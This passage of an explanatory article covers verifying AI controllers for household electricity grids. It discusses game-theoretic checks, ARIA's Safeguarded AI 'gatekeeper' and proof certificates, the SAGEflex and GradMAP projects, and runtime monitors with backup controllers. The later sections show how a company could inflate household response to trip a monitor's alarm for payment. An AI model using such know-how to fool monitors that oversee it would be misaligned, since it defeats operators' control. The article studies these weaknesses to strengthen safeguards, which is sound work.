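Households may also take a long time to reach an equilibrium, or never reach one. Suppose that, under the original payments, each neighbour makes the choice that would have paid best against the other's choice the day before. If one starts by following and the other by chasing, they swap roles every day for ever. The cable happens to handle the load on those days, but a proof about either equilibrium would not cover them.

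People also make imperfect choices. A common model of this makes the odds of choosing an option rise with how much more it pays. If each extra euro a day multiplies the odds by 20, the neighbours can settle into each following on about 93 per cent of days, and both chase on about 0.5 per cent. If an extra euro multiplies the odds by only 4.5, each follows on half of all days, and both chase on 25 per cent. Each household's mistakes make following less worthwhile for the other, which leads to more chasing. The wear payment helps here too, reducing the 25 per cent to about 4 per cent, but that is still too high for a specification that allows 1 per cent.

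These results require a figure for how strongly people respond to money. An alternative is to specify a range of behaviour without explaining it. Parker illustrates this with a robot whose chance of moving as intended is known only within a range. The program finds the plan with the best worst-case result over that range, which gives a safe lower bound on performance. If the operator knows that each of two neighbours chases on at most 10 per cent of days, and they decide independently, both chase on at most 1 per cent of days. But if they watch the same price and choose the same days, both could chase on as many as 10 per cent. A robust model therefore needs a range for how much people's choices coincide as well as for how often each person chases.

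An AI controller can be checked the same way once its training has stopped. The checker looks up the controller's action in each state, treats it as fixed, and finds the households' best response. If the controller keeps learning after deployment, its adjustable numbers become part of the state. A neural network may have millions of them, so an exhaustive check is no longer possible. The engineers would then have to freeze the controller between checks, or restrict its actions to a set they have verified against every possible response.

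### Coalitions and longer streets

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, whereas an rPATL question can be about any coalition of players. This is useful for household electricity because one company may operate the batteries in many homes and can change how they all behave at once.

If the households are identical, only the size of the coalition matters, so a group of seven needs seven checks, one for each size. If all seven differ, there are 127 possible coalitions. With 30 different households there are more than a billion, so engineers would have to concentrate on likely ones, such as the customers of a single company.

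The size of the game is a more immediate limit. With seven households, the largest case Chen and colleagues tried, the model took up about 20 gigabytes of memory, and one question took nearly 18 minutes to answer. The game grows more slowly than the exponential rate they described, because the manager contacts one household per step and no load lasts more than four steps, so at most four loads can run at once. Counting the possible combinations under these limits gives sizes within 8 per cent of the published ones. For 30 households, the same count gives about 24 billion states, which would need roughly 75,000 gigabytes.

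If the households were identical, a checker could avoid most of this by tracking how many steps each running load had left, without recording which household was running it. There would be 42 combinations of remaining times, or fewer than 400 if the checker also recorded which loads belonged to the coalition, however many households there were. Parker lists this kind of symmetry reduction as a direction for future work. It becomes less effective as households differ more, and real households differ in what they own and when they are at home.

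Small models are still useful for finding faults. If a household can profit from cheating in a group of three, there is good reason to suspect the same in a group of 300. Showing that no household can profit from cheating in a group of seven is much weaker evidence that a larger group is safe.

The checker also cannot find a trick that requires an action missing from the model. In the microgrid game, a household can run only one load at a time, and the manager is equally likely to contact each household. A family that registered as two households would be contacted twice as often and could run two loads at once. No strategy in the game includes registering twice, so even a proof against every strategy would not cover it.

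## A grid-flexibility project in the ARIA Safeguarded AI programme

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has funded research on controlling home batteries, heat pumps and car chargers in far larger numbers than in the microgrid game, which has seven households. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body that Parliament created, runs the programme. David Dalrymple, lead author of the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann has since succeeded him.

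### The programme and its changes

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks and limits what other AI systems may do. The gatekeeper needs a world model, a specification and a proof certificate, which Ammann's programme defines as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification.

Finding a certificate can be hard even when checking it is easy. For the earlier proof about the 100 MW shortage, covering every battery response g from 0 to 1, the checker only has to calculate 100 − g·x for the extreme values of g and x. The four results are 100, 100, 100 and 0, all within the permitted range, so it accepts the proof. It cannot check whether g will actually stay at or below 1.

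In August 2024, Ammann's programme offered £5.4 million to about ten teams that would prepare test problems and specifications in areas such as transport, supply chains and energy. One suggested topic was real-time power dispatch. The teams would write their first models by hand, and a second phase would fund two to four projects to apply the programme's tools. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using the result by 2028.

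The second phase never took place. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had cancelled a separate machine-learning track because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's programme later dropped the second call for projects that control physical systems, let the existing ones finish, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's May 2026 thesis also starts with cybersecurity and lists energy dispatch in an appendix of possible applications.

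ARIA's stated reason was urgency, but software is also easier to verify than a grid controller when people adapt to it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Attackers adapt to a firewall, but engineers can define every message it might receive and prove that it handles all of them correctly. On a grid, households can buy new equipment, which changes the system that a proof about the controller describes.

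### Whether people are "known in principle"

The 2024 call required problems to be "known in principle", so their main difficulties could not be unsolved scientific questions. Warning signs were a lack of scientific consensus about important parts of the model and difficulty measuring in enough detail. Ideally, the only difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Problems also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions do not swamp the prediction.

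The electrical side of a local grid largely meets the first criterion, because engineers have used its equations for decades, though the data they put into those equations may be poor. According to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026), operators can typically observe only some of the connection points, and incomplete records and ageing cables make the simulated grid differ from the real one. Engineers could correct some of these errors by measuring the cables.

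Nobody can measure how households will respond to a controller they have not yet encountered, and researchers have no agreed estimate to use instead. In the studies of price-driven car charging described earlier, the increase in peak demand ranged from 5 to 260 per cent, depending on what they assumed about prices and drivers.

The second criterion does not address adaptation. With g at 0.9, the 100 MW grid settles at the same imbalance wherever it starts, so it is predictable in ARIA's sense. But engineers who expect g to be 0.5 will predict a shortage of 66.7 MW when the real one is 52.6 MW. Whether the grid meets the criterion also depends on how many batteries people buy, because with g at 1.2 it fails, as a starting difference of 1 MW grows to 38 MW after 20 intervals.

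ARIA probably did not mean to exclude systems whose users adapt. Its list of possible topics includes epidemiology and personalised teaching, where people respond to what a controller does. It also includes keeping network models up to date as homes install solar panels. A system with adapting users can reasonably qualify if engineers can bound what people will do without predicting it exactly.

### SAGEflex and GradMAP

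SAGEflex, short for Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid-Edge Flexibility, was a project in the first phase. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives the project's dates as 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. Its leaders were Thomas Morstyn, who works on power systems, and Jakob Foerster, who works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn at the same time.

Britain will have to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, too many for one central computer to direct. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's research group, PSAL Oxford, presents multi-agent learning as a way to coordinate them, but says that companies cannot adopt it because it lacks safety guarantees. The project set out to write test problems, build a software platform for training and testing, and extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper method. The page lists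 two key outputs. One uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power use of AI data centres to help stabilise the grid, and the other, GradMAP, trains controllers for household devices.

*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulates 1,000 homes on a standard test network, each with one controllable device. There are 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. The test includes no electric vehicles, although the method could be extended to them. Each device is controlled by its own small neural network. Every 15 minutes, the neural network receives eight numbers, including the time, the electricity prices, the outdoor temperature, the state of the device and the local voltage, and sets how much power the device should use or produce. The neural networks do not communicate with each other.

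The 1,000 networks train together in a simulator. Each round simulates 500 days and adds up the running costs and the penalties for breaking voltage or device limits. The penalties grow as long as the violations continue. GradMAP then calculates how a small change in each device's power would have changed the total, and uses the result to adjust all the networks.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would find these effects by trial and error, whereas GradMAP derives them from the equations of the grid. This is awkward because voltages depend on currents and currents depend on voltages, so a solver has to repeat its calculation until the two agree. GradMAP uses only the settled result, a technique called implicit differentiation. On the 100 MW grid, the settled imbalance satisfies x = 100 − g·x, and it follows that x changes by

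−x/(1 + g)

for each unit of g. With g at 0.5 and x at 66.7, this is −44.4, so raising g by 0.01 lowers the settled imbalance by about 0.44 MW. Nobody has to run the intervals again to find this out.

The calculation is still slow for a whole network, so GradMAP reuses each result for 80 rounds of small adjustments. A penalty discourages adjustments that move the devices' outputs too far from those the result was correct for. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation, and GradMAP reached the same cost three to five times faster than a version that recalculated the effects every time.

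Zhou and colleagues based the uncertainty in the model on measured demand from British homes, recorded solar and temperature data, and the prices of a tariff that changes every half hour. They trained the networks on 12 months of data and tested them on the following January. Costs were about 12 per cent lower than under a simple rule that left the batteries idle, held indoor temperatures steady and ran the generators at full power. That rule is easy to beat, but GradMAP also had the lowest costs of the learning methods tested.

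The voltage results are more important for a guarantee. The test network has three phases, which are separate circuits that share the load, and voltage should stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. On one January day, the highest voltages were:

| Phase | Trained on prices only | Trained on prices and voltage limits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.081 | 1.058 |
| Second | 1.049 | 1.055 |
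| Third | 1.086 | 1.060 |

Training on the limits cut the largest violation by about three quarters and raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724. But all three phases still exceeded 1.05, including the second, which had been within the limit before. The penalty counts only the largest violation at each moment, so training may have reduced a larger violation elsewhere by creating a smaller one on this phase. GradMAP reduces violations but does not prove that there are none. On this day the controllers would fail a specification of 1.05 even though every household behaved exactly as the model assumed.

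*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) presents a related method that coordinates batteries in a district of buildings and limits the district's average use of grid power. A district with an average limit of 100 kW could therefore draw 50 kW half the time and 150 kW the other half.

### The behaviour that GradMAP holds fixed

GradMAP models devices in detail but includes very little human behaviour. Its batteries lose more energy at low power, and its heat pumps warm homes that leak heat. Each household's other demand comes from recorded data, so it stays the same whatever the controllers do. Prices don't respond to demand either. The same 1,000 devices take part throughout, and each one follows its neural network. No owner overrides a device, changes the temperature setting, leaves the scheme or buys a bigger battery.

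Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume cooperative agents and externally set prices, and that they leave market design, profit-sharing and baselines to others. Treating prices as external is reasonable for 1,000 homes, which are too few to move a national market, but not for the millions of devices SAGEflex is aimed at. The response of that many devices would change the price, as the response of cars does in Hirth's simulation of Germany.

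The assumption of cooperation is a problem even on a small network. Respecting the voltage limits cost an extra $272 on the test day, or 27 cents per home. That cost may be shared unevenly, because part of it came from generators that reduced their output. An owner who lost several dollars a day might switch to software that follows only the price. If enough owners did so, the voltages would move back towards the higher values in the table. The remaining devices can measure their local voltage and might partly compensate, but their training never included nearby devices that followed only the price.

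An earlier Oxford thesis, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility* (Charbonnier, 2023), reached a similar conclusion. It found that voltage problems could be 43 per cent less likely with cooperating devices than with uncoordinated ones, but that participants would still need a market mechanism that rewarded cooperation.

### Five assumptions about behaviour

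A guarantee for a controller of this kind would need explicit limits on how people respond. Suppose a local substation can supply 2,500 kW and 800 of the homes it serves have a battery or car charger. Total demand at the normal price is at most 1,500 kW. When there is surplus wind power, the controller cuts the price by 5 pence, waits 15 minutes, and cuts it again only if demand has not risen.

If N homes follow the price, and each uses up to s more kilowatts for every penny of a price cut Δ, the engineers plan for a demand of

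1,500 + N·s·Δ + 3σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

The last term is a margin for unpredictable variation. σ is the standard deviation of one home's response, here 1.5 kW, and ρ is the correlation between any two homes, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together.

With 400 homes, s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the result is 2,476 kW, just within the limit. Each row below changes only one assumption.

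| Assumption | Original limit | Possible change | Resulting demand (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response per home | 0.2 kW per penny | New software raises it to 0.3 | 2,676 |
| Delay | 15 minutes | Devices respond later, so the controller cuts the price twice | 2,876 |
| Correlation | 0.1 | More homes use the same app, which raises it to 0.2 | 2,709 |
| Participation | Half of the 800 homes | 60 per cent follow the price | 2,669 |
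| New entry | No new devices | 80 more homes buy one, and half of them follow the price | 2,573 |

Each of these changes takes demand above 2,500 kW, and they are likely to happen together. A popular new app could raise response, correlation and participation at once, which would bring demand to 3,190 kW.

The margin of three standard deviations is a further assumption. If the variation follows a bell curve, demand exceeds the margin about 0.1 per cent of the time. Without assuming a bell curve, the engineers can prove only that this happens at most 10 per cent of the time. If the controller relies on homes to use less during a shortage, the guarantee also needs minimum values for response and participation.

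### What physical protection can enforce

Some properties hold regardless of what people want or learn. A circuit breaker disconnects a cable that carries too much current, and a battery stops charging when it is full. In GradMAP's model, the limits on a battery's stored energy likewise hold automatically at every step, but the networks have to learn to stay within the voltage limits.

A breaker protects the cable by cutting off the customers. Hardware can therefore enforce the specification "the cable never overheats", but whether homes keep their supply depends on how much power people try to use. A verifier who proved only that the cable never overheats could certify a controller that causes a blackout every evening.

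Hardware limits can also protect the supply. If the substation's operator limited each of the 800 devices to 1.25 kW, together they would add at most 1,000 kW, and total demand would stay within 2,500 kW as long as all other demand stayed below 1,500 kW. But a car that needs 10 kWh would take eight hours to charge, and the operator would also have to control how many new devices people connect. It makes sense to keep such a strict limit for emergencies and rely on assumptions about behaviour the rest of the time, provided that someone checks those assumptions.

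### Trials, staged rollout and limits on policy change

A randomised trial can measure the response per home. If 1,000 homes receive a 5 pence price cut and 1,000 do not, and individual demand has a standard deviation of 1.5 kW, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.026 kW per penny, which is small enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.3 kW per penny. The operator could keep the measurement current by running the trial permanently, with small random price changes for a few homes.

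A trial with homes scattered across the country can't measure how strongly electricity demand is correlated among homes on the same substation. The operator has to randomise whole neighbourhoods to measure that, and 2,000 homes on 20 substations then give only 20 observations of how a substation behaves.

CrowdFlex, a project led by Britain's system operator NESO, has already run three seasons of trials with more than 100,000 customers of two companies, according to Atherton's *Exploring domestic flexibility for a smarter grid*. The Smith Institute's *Forecasting domestic flexibility to power Net Zero* describes work with NESO on forecasts trained on the results. These forecasts should be a much better starting point than guesses, but they reflect how customers responded to the offers in the trials, and a controller that makes different offers may get different responses.

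A staged rollout extends the controller to more homes only after each stage has gone well. Adding whole neighbourhoods is better than adding a few homes in each, because a new peak may appear only when nearly everyone takes part, as in the simulation of Bern. A neighbourhood with full participation would reveal that peak without affecting the rest of the country. Early stages can also look worse than a full rollout would, as in Hirth's simulation, because cars in a few neighbourhoods barely move the national price that would otherwise spread out their charging. Each stage has to last long enough for people to buy equipment and change their habits, which could take years.

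Limits on policy change keep behaviour from shifting too far between checks, and engineers can add the possible shift to their safety margin, as they do for automated cars. But if a device's setting runs from −1 (full discharge) to 1 (full charge) and each monthly update may move it by 0.1, it can still go from one extreme to the other in 20 months. A limit can also delay a repair, because the safe policy may be far from the current one if people have become much more responsive. GradMAP also restricts how far outputs move, but it does so to keep the training calculations accurate, before any household has responded.

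### A monitor for rising response

The system still needs to be monitored in operation, even with these measures in place. Ammann proposes runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. At the substation, the most useful quantity to monitor is the total response, measured in kilowatts per penny. The guarantee allows 80, or 0.2 for each of 400 homes. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 5 pence price cut would raise demand to 2,500 kW if the response were about 85.

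Suppose the response is 50 when the controller starts work and then rises by 3 a week. Each week, the monitor estimates the response from the controller's price changes, subtracts 55, and adds the result to a running score. If the score would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. If the score exceeds 20, the monitor raises an alarm.

| Week | Estimated response (kW per penny) | Score | Demand after a 5 pence cut (kW) |
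|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0 | 2,336 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 2,316 |
| 3 | 57 | 2 | 2,361 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2,381 |
| 5 | 59 | 12 | 2,371 |
| 6 | 66 | 23 | 2,406 |

The alarm comes in week 6, when no estimate has yet come near 80. At this rate of increase, the operator has more than six weeks before the response reaches 85. If the response stayed at 50 and the weekly estimates had independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 6, false alarms would occur about once every 25 years. Real errors fit these assumptions less well, since a cold week changes how all the heat pumps respond.

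The monitor would be too slow to catch a sudden change. If a software update raised the response to 110 overnight, the next 5 pence cut could bring demand to 2,626 kW before the monitor had a new estimate. The controller could first try a 1 penny cut, which would be safe and might reveal the change. But devices with price thresholds, like the simulated Belgian batteries, may ignore a 1 penny cut and switch to full power at 5 pence.

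The monitor also provides no new information while the price stays the same, which is another reason to keep varying it slightly. It measures only the average response. Devices could become more strongly correlated without changing that average, so the operator would need a second monitor for how much demand varies.

### Backup controllers and people who learn to trigger them

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safe response. For automated systems, Ammann describes combining a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. At the substation, the backup could charge a flat price and limit every device to 1.25 kW. The backup should not depend on the assumption that has just failed, so one that used different prices to steer people would be a poor choice.

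The certificate also has to cover the switch to the backup. Suppose the alarm comes after two hours of high prices, during which 400 cars have postponed charging at 3 kW each. If the backup introduced the flat price before the device limits, the cars could add 1,200 kW at once and raise demand from 1,500 to 2,700 kW. With the limits already in place, they would add only 500 kW.

People might learn to trigger the backup if they gain from it. Suppose the operator pays each home £1 for every day the limits apply, and one company manages the devices in 100 of the 400 responsive homes. Its homes contribute 12.5 of the total response of 50. If the company makes them respond three times as strongly, the total rises to 75, and the score goes up by 20 a week. The alarm goes off in the second week, and the company's customers together receive £100 a day until the operator restores the main controller.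 JPMorgan's traders profited from the make-whole payment, another form of protection, in much the same way.

A company that stays just below the alarm level is much less concerning, because the guarantee still covers that level of response. The operator can remove the reason to trigger the alarm by paying each home a fixed amount per year, no matter how often the limits apply. Customers who need to charge their cars in the evening would then lose from an alarm, but those who dislike high evening prices might still gain from the flat price. Engineers could include the backup's prices and payments in a game-based check of the main controller to look for groups of customers who would be better off after an alarm.
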